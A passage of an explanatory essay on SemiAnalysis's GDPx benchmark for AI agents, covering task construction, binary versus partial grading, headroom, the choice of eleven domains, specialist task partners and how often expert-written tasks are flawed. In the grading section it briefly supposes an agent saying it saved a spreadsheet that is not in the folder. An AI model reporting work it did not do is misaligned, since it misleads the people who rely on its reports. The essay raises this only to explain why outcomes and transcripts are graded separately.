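# SemiAnalysis's GDPx benchmark: how it is built and scored

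## What GDPx is and the terms needed to read it

GDPx is a benchmark for AI systems that do professional work. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a fixed way of marking them, so that people can compare systems. The research firm SemiAnalysis launched GDPx on 1 November 2026. Max Kan, Andrew Megalaa and Dylan Patel of the firm wrote the launch post, dated 2 November. GDPx tests agents, which are AI models that work through many steps with tools such as a terminal, files or a browser. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) say their goal is to build the "world's best benchmark for general agentic capabilities", which means skill at this kind of work across many fields.

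SemiAnalysis' *GDPx*, the benchmark's website, lists 206 tasks in eleven domains for version 1.0. A task is one assignment, with its own instructions, files, tools and grading method. The domains are chip design, hardware design, materials science, biology, cybersecurity, software engineering, finance, law, quantitative trading (buying and selling securities using mathematical models), alignment (research on making AI systems behave as people intend) and recursive self-improvement, or RSI (using AI to build better AI). Kan and colleagues chose the fields where they expect the best models to matter most. They decided against basing the choice on shares of GDP or on O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and the work done in them.

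SemiAnalysis made the tasks with 14 specialist companies, its data partners. Three worked on chip design, two on materials science and one on each of the other nine domains. Kan and colleagues credit the past year's improvement in single-domain benchmarks largely to start-ups that build RL environments. An RL environment is a simulated workplace with tasks and graders. Developers use it to test a model or to train one by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns high grades.

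The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12.0%.

### SemiAnalysis and its earlier benchmarks

SemiAnalysis is an independent firm that studies the semiconductor and AI supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the models that run on them. It publishes a newsletter with more than 318,000 subscribers, maintains data models for institutions and does consulting. Before GDPx, its best-known tests measured hardware. One of them has "agent" in its name, which makes them easy to confuse with GDPx.

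*InferenceMAX* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, October 2025) introduced a test of inference, which is the running of a trained model to produce output. Every night, the test's software ran popular open models on hundreds of chips and recorded how much text each chip could produce and how fast that text reached a single user. A chip that serves many users at once produces more text in total but serves each user more slowly. SemiAnalysis has since renamed the test InferenceX. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, August 2026) added a scenario that copies the traffic of coding agents, starting from 393 anonymised recordings of SemiAnalysis's own sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

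According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, AgentX replays those sessions with synthetic text, keeping the length of each message, the pauses between messages and the pattern of repeated text. The server must generate text up to a requested length, even if the model would have stopped sooner. An AgentX run therefore has no real task for the model to complete correctly. Its results describe the speed and cost of chips and serving software, while a GDPx score describes the quality of a model's work.

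### One task from instructions to grade

An invented finance task shows how such a score comes about. A manufacturer has borrowed money on the condition that its total debt stays below a set multiple of its yearly earnings. The agent gets a folder with the loan agreement, a later amendment, two years of accounts and a half-built spreadsheet. It must extend the forecast by four quarters, find the first quarter in which the company would break the condition, and work out how much debt the company would have to repay to avoid that. It must leave a one-page memo and the finished spreadsheet in the folder.

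A language model on its own can't open a folder. It takes in text and puts out text, and the harness does the rest. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, passes messages back and forth and sets limits. The model's first message might be a request to list the files. The harness carries out the request and returns the list, the model asks for the loan agreement, the harness returns its text, and so on for perhaps a hundred rounds, until the model reports that it has finished or runs into a limit. A result therefore belongs to the pair. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, makes this point: anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and the model together. A strong model with a clumsy spreadsheet tool may well lose to a weaker one with a good tool. (Anthropic's name for this software is the "agent harness"; its "evaluation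 harness" is the outer system that hands out tasks, records the steps and adds up the grades.)

An attempt is one full run of an agent on one task. Anthropic calls this a "trial", and SemiAnalysis also calls it a "rollout". Suppose the third-quarter forecast shows debt of $190 million and yearly earnings of $50 million, a ratio of 3.8. The original agreement allowed a ratio of 4.0, but the amendment lowered the limit to 3.5. An agent that has read both documents reports a breach and a repayment of $15 million, which brings the debt down to $175 million, or 3.5 times earnings. An agent that skipped the amendment writes a fluent memo reporting no breach.

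In some fields, an attempt can fail before the work has properly begun and may leave nothing to mark, however capable the model is. If the task were to find a weakness in a computer network, for example, the model might decline to do it, which is called a refusal. A safety classifier, a separate system that blocks a model's input or output when it looks dangerous, might also stop the attempt.

When the attempt ends, a grader grades the result. The grader can be a program, another AI model or a person. For the loan task, a program could open the spreadsheet and check that the repayment comes to $15 million, while a model reads the memo. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, which is the full record of what the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the state of the agent's environment when it finishes. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent tells the customer that the flight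 is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In the loan task, an agent can similarly say it saved the spreadsheet when the folder contains no such file.

Work like a memo has no single correct wording, so a grader often needs a rubric, which is a list of criteria for grading it. The rubric for the loan task might have eight criteria, including the right limit, quarter and sum, a forecast whose formulas work, and a memo of no more than a page. Partial grading allows any grade between 0 and 1, so an attempt that meets six of the eight criteria gets 0.75 if they all count equally. Under binary grading, the same attempt gets 0, because an attempt earns 1 only if it meets the whole standard.

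Binary and partial grading each have advantages. A memo that is three-quarters right is of little use to a finance director if the part about the breach is wrong, and binary grading reflects that. But it also gives a nearly correct answer the same score as no answer, and if a task is hard enough, every model gets that score. GDPx uses binary grading by default for its finance and legal tasks, and at launch almost every model scored exactly 0 on them. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, switched to partial grading for a second version of the ranking to get more signal from those two domains.

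### Headroom and saturation

Each model gets one score, which combines its grades from all the tasks. A benchmark's headroom is the gap between the best current score and the highest possible one. GDPx had 88 percentage points of headroom at launch. By 26 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3%, which left about 81. Kan and colleagues consider this difficulty the most notable thing about GDPx. They write that other benchmarks often start with the top model already above 50%, and so have less room to tell future models apart.

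A benchmark is saturated when its top scores are so high that it no longer separates models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text-based benchmarks for language models and found saturation in nearly half, more often in the older ones. Benchmarks curated by experts resisted saturation better, but keeping the test data private made little difference. They count a benchmark as saturated only if the top models' scores are statistically alike and close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are alike but not close to the ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated, and scores may spread out again with a better generation of models.

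Headroom rules out saturation, then, but it doesn't guarantee that a benchmark can tell today's models apart. Akhtar and colleagues compare the best model's score, *s*₁, with the score of the fifth best, *s*₅. With *n* test items, the standard error of the gap between them is roughly

√( *s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*n* + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)/*n* )

and the gap has to be about twice that size (1.96 times) before it counts as real. At launch the first and fifth models on GDPx scored 12.0% and 8.5%. With *n* = 206 the standard error is 3.0 points, so the gap of 3.5 points falls well short of the 5.8 it would need. By late November the scores were 19.3% and 10.9%, and that gap, 8.4 points, does clear its threshold of 6.9. This is rough arithmetic. It treats the GDPx score as a plain average over 206 tasks, and it ignores the fact that all the models face the same tasks, which makes a comparison between them sharper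 than the formula allows. On the other hand, Akhtar and colleagues' own default is much stricter: it replaces *n* with its square root, here about 14, and then neither gap counts. Still, the direction is what one would hope for from a hard benchmark. The leading models sat close together at first and spread out as better ones arrived.

### How long tasks differ from questions with one answer

Older tests of language models mostly consisted of questions. The model replied to each prompt, and a program checked the reply against an answer key. A wrong answer to one question did not affect the next.

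The steps in a long task depend on each other. The agent that overlooked the amendment may make no further mistakes, and its memo will still be wrong. Anthropic names this as a main difficulty of testing agents, because they change their surroundings as they work and so their mistakes can spread and compound. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and any error is fatal, it completes a 30-step task with probability 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, and a 100-step task with probability 13%. An agent can therefore score low on long tasks even though it gets most individual steps right. Real agents do better than this when they notice and repair their own errors, a skill that a set of separate questions hardly tests.

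Long assignments also lack an answer key, because they can have several good results, including some that their designers didn't think of. Anthropic's guide describes a flight-booking problem in a benchmark called τ²-bench that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed under the test's rules, even though it found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better solution than the expected one.

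Chance also plays a larger part. A model's output varies from run to run, and over a hundred steps small differences can lead to very different results, so testers often run several attempts at each task. The score depends heavily on how they count those attempts. An agent that solves a given task one time in five will probably fail a single attempt, but over five attempts it has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once and a 0.03% chance of succeeding every time.

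The last difference is that long tasks are harder to write fairly, because they have many places where unfairness can go unnoticed. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work in a computer terminal, that found this kind of flaw: if a task asks for a script without specifying where to save it, but the tests look in one particular place, an agent can fail through no fault of its own. Anthropic advises that two experts in the field should independently reach the same verdict on an attempt, and that each task should come with a reference solution to prove it is solvable. It also warns that when a leading model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is most likely broken, a warning that applies to any benchmark as hard as GDPx.

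That makes the near-zero scores in finance and law ambiguous by themselves, since very hard tasks and faulty ones would both produce them. Kan and colleagues write that anyone making a finance or cybersecurity task that the best models solve less than 20% of the time needs real expertise in the field to be sure the task is "hard for the right reasons". They say this is why they brought in specialist companies.

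## Choosing the eleven domains

SemiAnalysis chose the domains by an argument about money. Kan and colleagues made it in a few sentences of the launch post, and it runs in three steps:

1. The first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come mainly from sectors where the best models bring a high return on their cost, and not evenly from the whole economy.
2. A benchmark that tracks the progress of the best models should cover the work in which those models will matter most.
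3. The eleven domains are that work.

SemiAnalysis concludes that building a general benchmark on shares of GDP or on O*NET is a mistake. That conclusion depends only on the first two premises. The third justifies GDPx's own list, so a reader could accept the criticism of other benchmarks and still doubt the choice of the eleven domains.

### Where businesses use AI and pay for it

The first premise is a forecast, which the launch post introduces with "We believe". Nobody can check it until the trillion dollars has come in, but we can at least use present data to see whether current trends support it.

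Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI in any business function. In early May 2026, 19.8% of businesses nationally said yes, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The rate was 39.7% in the information sector (software, publishing, telecoms and the like), 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail. Use also rises with firm size. In the October figures, charted in Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the rate was 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8% for those with 20 to 49. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found even higher rates of 50–60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance.

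So use is uneven, but these rates count firms, so a bakery that drafts one advert a fortnight with AI counts as much as a bank running thousands of agents. Payment records have the same weakness. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reported that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, puts the September figure at 55.9%, based on the transactions of businesses on Ramp, a payments platform. Ramp's customers are evidently more likely than most businesses to use AI, since the rate for all businesses was 24.6% in the Census survey that ended on 4 October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

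Volume of use is a closer proxy for spending. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* compares business customers by the amount of text its models produce per active user. In June 2026 the top tenth of firms got 8.3 times as much as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January. The gap was widest in information and technology (11.7 times), but even the narrowest, in manufacturing, was 5.3 times. Use at typical firms varied little by industry. Heavy use is concentrated, but it seems to be concentrated in particular firms at least as much as in particular sectors, which doesn't quite match the premise.

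AI use clusters in certain types of work. Coding and running systems or agents made up nearly 75% of the messages that OpenAI's business customers sent to agents. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) attributes roughly 30% of Claude use to computer and mathematical occupations, which make up 4% of US jobs.

The premise also depends on buyers saving the best models for valuable work, and there is some direct evidence that they do. In the March edition of the same index, Anthropic (2026) measured how often people chose Opus, then its strongest class of model. For every extra $10 in the hourly wage normally paid for a task, the share of conversations using Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai, the consumer product, and by 2.8 points on the API, through which businesses build Claude into their own software. At those rates, Opus's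 share would be about 10 points higher for a $100-an-hour task than for a $30-an-hour task on Claude.ai, and about 20 points higher on the API. This is only a modest tilt towards valuable work. The June edition found a similar but noisy pattern in the amount of text processed. Marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about their tasks used about 2.5 times as much text. But pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, and conversations about their tasks used a twentieth as much.

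The most important disagreement is about whether AI's impact is becoming more or less uneven. Kan and colleagues expect it to become more uneven, an argument they repeated on 26 November. Anthropic's API figures fit that view, with the ten most common tasks making up 33% of traffic in February 2026, up from 28% the previous August. On Claude.ai, however, the top ten's share fell from 24% in November to 19% in February. OpenAI's figures also show agents spreading. Between February and June, weekly business users of Codex, its coding agent, grew 108-fold in legal work and 41-fold in both sales and recruiting, against fivefold in engineering. Growth on that scale probably starts from very few users, so it is weak evidence of present revenue. Still, it is what we would expect if software simply adopted agents first. OpenAI says this happened because code comes with clear context and with tests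 that make results easy to check, and that other office work is now following. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) shows a comparable pattern among five large industries. Workers in finance and professional services used generative AI most, but use grew fastest in manufacturing.

None of these series measures AI revenue by industry. Quilici and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote that business spending on OpenAI's agents overtook spending on ChatGPT in April 2026. That is a good reason to test agents, but it compares products, so it doesn't show which fields to test them in. On the evidence so far, the first premise is right about the present, at least for coding and a minority of heavy users, but unproven about the next trillion dollars.

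### Should a test of progress follow the money?

The argument for the second premise is about price. Kan and colleagues argued in November that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2, a strong and expensive Anthropic model, let alone its successors. If a cheap model does a job well enough, the buyer gains nothing from a better one, and a test full of such jobs would soon be saturated. Epoch AI, a research group, describes a task of this sort in its review of benchmarks of economic value. The model plays a service representative at a government agency and must search the web for facts, then write an email about a retirement savings plan.

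But a field's value to AI companies doesn't determine how hard its work is, and fields outside the GDPx list have hard work too. Surge AI, a company that sells training data, built a benchmark called GDP.pdf from 100 professional tasks that depend on reading complicated documents. Its ten domains include insurance, real estate, construction and healthcare. Every leading model scored under 30% at launch. Surge AI later reported 30.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions. The low scores are partly due to binary grading. The best model at launch met about 77% of the criteria on average but passed only 25% of tasks. These results also come from a vendor testing models on its own benchmark, and the models are no longer the newest. Even so, they show that a benchmark can include insurance claims and still be hard.

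SemiAnalysis picked the domains by forecasting where models will matter, so GDPx can't be used to check that forecast. If insurers turned out to be the best customers for frontier models, GDPx scores wouldn't show it. This isn't a problem for someone comparing two models at chip design, but it matters a good deal to anyone who takes rising scores as a sign that AI is reaching the most valuable parts of the economy.

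### How well the data support the list

The launch post supports the third premise with a forecast rather than a measured ranking of fields, so the measured evidence has to come from outside data. Those data support the choice of some domains much better than others.

Software engineering has by far the strongest case for inclusion on every measure of agent use above. Finance also has strong support from the Census rates and from OpenAI's report on the state of enterprise AI (2025), which lists it among the three sectors with the largest use, along with professional services and technology. The evidence for law is the 108-fold growth cited above. Quantitative trading has less evidence, from Anthropic's March report, in which automated trading and market monitoring at least doubled their share of API traffic in three months.

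Usage figures are much less helpful for chip design, hardware design, materials science and biology. Surveys report on whole sectors such as manufacturing, so they don't show chip designers separately. These fields employ few people, but a small number of firms could well pay enormous sums for a model that designs better chips or finds better materials. SemiAnalysis studies the chip industry and may well be a better guide to this than a household or business survey, though its view is still a judgement.

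GDPx leaves out some kinds of work in which AI is heavily used. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms using AI most commonly used it in sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%), and IT (41%). Only IT has an obvious counterpart in GDPx. The benchmark also omits education, which the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* places among the leading sectors nationally for AI use, alongside information, professional services and finance. AI use among healthcare businesses, at 27.6% in Kent Applied's figures, is slightly above the average for all businesses.

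Kan and colleagues have a fair answer to part of this. Their claim is about high returns on the strongest models, and drafting a cold sales email, though common, hardly requires one. The answer works less well for healthcare, where much of the work is difficult and mistakes have serious consequences.

### Research aims, a separate trading desk and three missing industries

On the benchmark's website, Kan and colleagues call all eleven domains "economically valuable". Two of them, RSI and alignment, are aims of AI research rather than industries, and much of that research takes place inside the companies that make the models. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents there worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. A lab that uses its own model for its own research makes no sale, so this use adds nothing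 directly to AI revenue, however much it grows.

The better argument for RSI is that it affects every other domain. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026), a blog post, cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the rate of AI research progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled since October 2025, mostly because of Anthropic's own use of AI. The post also warns that Anthropic withheld many data points and, with a share sale coming, had an interest in showing acceleration. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (not Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis) expects automated AI research to produce models as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. If he is even roughly right, RSI is the most important domain on the list, although a ranking by revenue would have left it out.

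Alignment needs yet another defence. One is that companies will give agents access to their accounts and systems only if they trust them, so progress in alignment opens up revenue elsewhere. Another is that alignment matters for its own sake. Both are reasonable, but neither makes alignment a sector with a high return. Kan and colleagues use the word "impactful" in their second premise, which is broad enough to cover RSI and alignment, but their first premise is only about revenue. The argument therefore switches from revenue to impact partway through, and these two domains qualify because of that switch.

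GDPx tests quantitative trading separately from finance, although official statistics would group them together. The work is different enough to justify a separate test, since a trading researcher writes code and tests statistical models, while a banker or analyst may spend the day on spreadsheets and memos. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led in quantitative trading, while almost all finance scores were zero. But each domain counts equally towards the GDPx score, so the choice of boundaries affects how much weight each kind of work gets. The split gives financial work two elevenths of the total, or 18%, and merging the two domains would reduce that to one tenth. Software engineering, cybersecurity, RSI and alignment, which all largely involve work on computers and AI, together make up 36%.

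The launch post names government, real estate and insurance as deliberate omissions. Census rates of AI use can't justify including finance but not insurance, because the two share a single rate of 33.9%. In real estate, CRE Daily's *AI Adoption Slows, Concentrates in US Knowledge Sectors* reports that 29.0% of businesses use AI, below the rates for information and finance but above the 24.6% for all businesses. The Census survey covers businesses, so it has no rate for government. Adoption data alone don't justify these omissions, though a low return on the very best models could.

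### What a sample of the whole economy can do

The other way to choose domains starts from the economy as it is. OpenAI's GDPval does this in part: OpenAI took industries that each contribute over 5% of US GDP and, within them, the mainly knowledge-based occupations with the largest total pay. The attraction of such a design is that every result comes with a weight. If work of type *i* accounts for a share *w*ᵢ of all wages, and a model succeeds on a share *p*ᵢ of representative tasks of that type, then

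*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

estimates the share of paid work, measured by wages, that the model can do. Economists need numbers of this kind. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, for instance, presents a model of the US economy that treats every job as a bundle of tasks, some of which AI automates, some of which it helps with and some of which it leaves alone. From assumptions about those tasks, the model works out growth, wages and unemployment. A benchmark that skips most occupations can supply little of what it needs.

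Suppose the eleven GDPx domains covered 15% of US wages (an invented figure), and a model could do 12% of the work in them. It could do at least 0.15 × 0.12, or 1.8%, of all paid work. How much of the other 85% it could do is unknown, so the true share could be anything up to 86.8%. A GDPx score doesn't support even the lower figure, because that calculation treats the benchmark's deliberately difficult tasks as typical of a day's work.

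A sample of the whole economy includes many tasks that current models already do well and few from small fields such as chip design, where a better model might be worth a great deal. GDPval also leaves out most physical jobs because it covers only knowledge work. So Kan and colleagues are right that GDP shares are a poor guide for comparing the strongest models on the most demanding work. But they go too far in calling the method a mistake in general, because it is the natural place to start for a question about jobs or output.

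GDPx measures how well models perform difficult tasks in eleven fields that SemiAnalysis expects to be valuable. Despite its name, it does not measure the share of American output that AI could produce, because its domains are not a sample of GDP and its score does not weight them by output. When the top score rose by about seven points in November, the best available model had become better at the tasks in those fields, but the share of output that AI could produce may have risen by much more than that in the same month, or by almost nothing.

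## Making the tasks with specialist companies

With the eleven fields settled, SemiAnalysis needed people who could write demanding assignments in each of them, and it turned to its data partners. A partner drafts a task, SemiAnalysis helps to revise it, and SemiAnalysis then does the final quality check. Kan and colleagues credit these companies on the benchmark's website:

| Domain | Data partners |
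|---|---|
| Chip design | Aria, Arcverex, Ergodex |
| Cybersecurity | Arithmetic |
| Biology | LatchBio |
| Finance | Living Context |
| Law | Chakra |
| Quantitative trading | Third Moment |
| Recursive self-improvement | Extrapolate |
| Hardware design | Beautiful Machines |
| Materials science | ValenceForge, Emulated |
| Alignment | Fleet |
| Software engineering | Datacurve |

An even split would give each partner about 15 of the 206 tasks and each domain about 19. Two faulty tasks would then make up about a tenth of a domain's tasks.

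Outside chip design and materials science, a model's score in a field also depends on how one company understands that field. The near-zero scores in finance and law, for instance, may partly reflect how Living Context and Chakra write tasks. This matters little when comparing two models, since both face the same tasks. But it's a good reason not to use GDPx to rank professions by how hard they are to automate.

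### Why SemiAnalysis went outside for expertise

Kan and colleagues say that as soon as they started on GDPx, they understood why GDPval did not yet have a worthy successor. The strongest models are already "pushing the boundaries of human knowledge", they write, so it takes an expert to write a task that those models solve less than 20% of the time.

An author can mostly check an easy task from the agents' results. If agents solve it nine times out of ten, it is solvable and independent attempts arrive at the reference answer, so the odd failure is probably the agent's fault. When agents solve a task less than a fifth of the time, most attempts fail, and the author has to decide for each failure whether the agent or the task was wrong. To do that, the author has to read a long, fluent, confidently written piece of professional work and find the mistake in it, if there is one. In the loan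 example, someone who doesn't know how amendments to loan agreements work could easily side with the wrong memo.

Expertise also matters earlier, when the author decides what should make a task difficult. An expert knows which judgements separate good work from bad in the field and can build the task around one of them. Anyone can write a task that models fail, for example by leaving a file out of the folder or asking for a forecast that the data can't support.

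This argument has a limit, because knowing a field and writing a good test are different skills. A brilliant lawyer may never have written instructions for a reader who can't call to ask for clarification. Specialist start-ups that build RL environments get practice at both skills, though that business gives them interests of their own. Hiring these companies therefore makes more sense than just hiring professionals, and the record of expert-written benchmarks, discussed below, supports that choice.

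### A software task from Datacurve's own benchmark

Datacurve, the partner for software engineering, also publishes a separate benchmark called DeepSWE. Its tasks show in unusual detail what a company in this business puts into a long coding task, though the ones Datacurve made for SemiAnalysis may look different.

Datacurve's *DeepSWE* (2026) has 113 tasks in TypeScript, Go, Python, JavaScript and Rust. Each task is a small package of files:

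- a settings file, which names the software project, the exact saved version of its code from which the agent starts, the programming language and the limits on computing resources;
- the instruction, which is the text the agent sees;
- a recipe for rebuilding the agent's working environment, in case the ready-made copy isn't available;
- the tests, which hold the verifier, the program that grades the result.

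For each attempt, the harness starts a fresh copy of the environment and gives the agent the instruction. The agent reads the code, decides what to change, makes the changes and stops without submitting a report or answer. The verifier then checks whether the altered software behaves as the instruction required.

According to Epoch AI, the tasks use 91 active open-source projects, but Datacurve wrote each task from scratch and never submitted the solution to the project itself. A model trained on public code therefore can't have memorised the answer from the project's later history, a common worry with tests built from past changes. The handwritten verifiers check what the software visibly does, so an agent that solves the problem in an unexpected way can still pass. The agent works in a sealed environment without internet access. Each configuration runs the whole suite four times, for a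 total of 452 attempts.

The lack of an internet connection makes the agent's job somewhat artificial, because working programmers look things up constantly. The task is still fair if the instruction and the project's files contain everything a competent programmer would need, and a quality check has to confirm that they do. A missing fact that a programmer could find online in thirty seconds may make the task impossible offline.

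There is only indirect evidence of how long GDPx's own tasks are. Kan and colleagues' website has a chart of performance against average cost per task, with a cost axis that runs from $1 to $50. Models that cost that much per task are producing and rereading a great deal of text, so the tasks are presumably long for most of them. But cost is a poor measure of human working time, because a task that costs $20 to run on an expensive model could take an expert only an hour.

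### Biology tasks from one step to a whole analysis

LatchBio, the biology partner, has published a series of benchmarks, and two of them show how a company can make the same kind of task much harder. Both cover single-cell RNA sequencing, a laboratory method that measures which genes are active in individual cells. The raw output is a very large table of counts. A scientist has to clean the data, sort the cells into types and compare them before drawing any conclusion.

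The shorter benchmark, *scBench* (2026), tests one step of that process at a time. The agent gets the data as they stood just before a step and has to carry it out. A deterministic program then checks whether the agent recovered a key biological result. Eight leading models scored between 29% and 53%. The laboratory technology that produced the data mattered as much as the choice of model, and accuracy fell by more than 40 percentage points on the less documented technologies.

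That drop raises the question of whether the tasks are fair. A biologist who works with an obscure instrument knows its quirks from experience, and a model that has read little about it doesn't, so the tasks could be hard for a good reason. But a task's author may know these quirks so well that they leave them out of the instructions. The score would look the same either way, so someone has to check whether a competent biologist from another laboratory could do the task with only the files provided.

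The longer benchmark removes the intermediate steps. LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology* introduces scBench-Long, whose 21 tasks start from raw or nearly raw data and prescribe no method. The agent has to plan the analysis, carry it out and reach a scientific conclusion that the data support. The subjects range from cancer to early development. Diks (2026) reports 1,068 completed attempts on scBench-Long. The best pairing of model and harness made three attempts at each task and passed 16 of 63, or 25.4%. This is below the range of scores on the short version, even though the long version came out four months later, when newer models were probably available.

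An even harder companion benchmark covers spatial biology, which also records where in a tissue each measurement comes from. According to LatchBio's *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology*, the benchmark has 24 tasks, and a single task may require the agent to combine several kinds of data, such as gene activity, microscope images of tissue and records of which cells descend from which. The best agents scored 11.1%, close to the top GDPx score of 12.0% at launch.

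These aren't GDPx tasks either, but they show that LatchBio can write biology tasks well under the 20% line, and one honest way to do it. The long tasks are harder because the agent has to make more of the decisions a scientist would also have to make, which gives errors more chances to compound.

A task that prescribes no method risks failing sound work, because two good scientists sometimes analyse the same data differently and reach different conclusions. The task's conclusion therefore has to be one that every sound method would reach. The more freedom the agent has, the more work the task's author must do to prove that only one answer is defensible. This makes Anthropic's advice that two experts should independently reach the same verdict particularly important.

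In November 2026, LatchBio tested 38 agent configurations on 49 protein tasks built from public data sets, and the best passed 49.7% of its runs. On 1 December it released BioBench-Hard, a collection of 80 of the most difficult tasks from its existing benchmarks, all "newly-improved". Revising the tasks as well as selecting them is sensible, because the hardest tasks in any collection are the most likely to have undiscovered faults.

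### Hard for the right reasons

An agent can fail a task because the work is difficult or because the task is defective. The loan task described earlier, with its easily overlooked amendment and $15 million repayment, is an example of difficult work, but small changes could make the task defective and lead to the same low score.

| Condition of the task | Example | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
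| Sound but hard | The amendment is in the folder, and the agent has to notice it | Low, and rightly so |
| Missing information | The author forgot to put the amendment in the folder | Too low |
| Wrong reference answer | The author overlooked the amendment and recorded "no breach" | Too low for careful agents, too high for careless ones |
| Grader too narrow | The program accepts $15 million only in one particular cell, which the instructions don't name | Too low |
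| Grader too loose | The program only checks that the memo mentions a breach | Too high |

Defects like these are common in published benchmarks. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of coding tasks, and sorted the serious problems into four categories. Some tests were overly strict and rejected many working submissions because they enforced details of the solution that weren't in the instructions. Some instructions left out requirements that the hidden tests enforced. Other instructions were misleading, pointing the model towards the wrong behaviour or contradicting the tests. Some tests covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution could pass.

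OpenAI counts a missing requirement as a fault in the instructions only if the agent couldn't reasonably have inferred it. This is a sensible rule, since real clients often leave things out and a good professional fills the gaps. But what someone can reasonably infer depends on the field. An outsider might call a task impossible because two clauses conflict, when a lawyer could tell at once which takes precedence. Experts can overlook a real fault at least as easily. They may leave a convention out of the instructions because they have followed it for so long that it no longer seems like one, although half the profession does things differently.

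SemiAnalysis's division of labour therefore makes some sense. An outsider reading the instructions for the first time is well placed to notice that something is missing, and the specialist can judge whether a competent colleague would need it. A wrong reference answer is harder to catch. SemiAnalysis knows chips very well, but to find an error in the expected answer to a materials science or biology task, its reviewer would need to be able to do the task or have a second specialist do it. I expect wrong reference answers to be the fault most likely to survive a final check by a generalist.

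### How often expert-written tasks are unfair

Kan and colleagues write that many popular benchmarks avoid the problem by releasing tasks that are "downright unfair", and they link to a post by Epoch AI in support.

Epoch AI began publishing audits of other people's benchmarks that autumn. It announced the project, Benchmark Reviews, on 8 October as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). On 23 October it reported four new verdicts, rating one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed" (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It looked at four more but found too little information to reach a verdict.

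Epoch found flaws in three of the four benchmarks on which it reached a verdict. That is a bad result, but it isn't an estimate of how many benchmarks are flawed, because four is a tiny sample and Epoch may well have started with benchmarks it had reason to doubt. The four without a verdict are almost as interesting, because Epoch specialises in this work and still couldn't tell whether they were sound.

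OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, found serious defects in many of its tasks. An automated pipeline flagged 200 tasks as broken (27.4%), and a separate human review identified 249 (34.1%), which implies a total of 730 tasks. The benchmark had these defects even though code can be tested by running it. Legal memos can't be tested that way, so hastily written legal tasks would probably be no better.

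Expert authors alone don't prevent flaws in a benchmark. *Every Benchmark is Broken*, a post by the blogger jonathanpgabor, gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. More than 1,000 subject experts contributed to it and competed for $500,000 in prizes. After its release, researchers at FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI for science, concluded that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. The post also lists LiveCodeBench Pro as broken, although medallists from international programming contests built it partly in response to flaws in an earlier test.

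Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, go further and argue that human checking can't reliably catch these faults. They write that tasks made by experts often contain unstated assumptions, incomplete descriptions of the working environment and brittle grading. They propose Auto Benchmark Audit, a system in which an AI agent inspects the tasks one at a time. It looks for problems such as hidden dependencies on the environment. For example, a task may run on its author's computer because the author once installed software that the agent being tested doesn't have.

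An AI auditor can find some faults even in tasks that AI can't solve. An agent doesn't have to complete a forecast to notice that the folder lacks the accounts needed for it. It can also compare the instructions with the grader's tests line by line, a tedious job that people do badly. It is less suited to catching wrong answers, because an auditor that can't do the work has little basis for disputing them. OpenAI's two totals loosely fit this picture, since people found 49 more broken tasks than the pipeline did, though the totals don't show how far the two lists overlapped. For a benchmark as hard as GDPx, an automated audit seems most useful as an extra check before the specialists review the tasks.

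### Why faulty tasks collect in a hard benchmark

Kan and colleagues use the 20% figure to specify how hard a task should be for the best models. Task writers can aim for that difficulty by designing tasks that ought to be hard, or by writing many candidates, letting current models attempt them and keeping only those that the models mostly fail. They usually do both, since they can hardly know a task's solve rate without trying it on a model. Any selection by failure has side effects, which apply to GDPx to the extent that its makers selected tasks this way.

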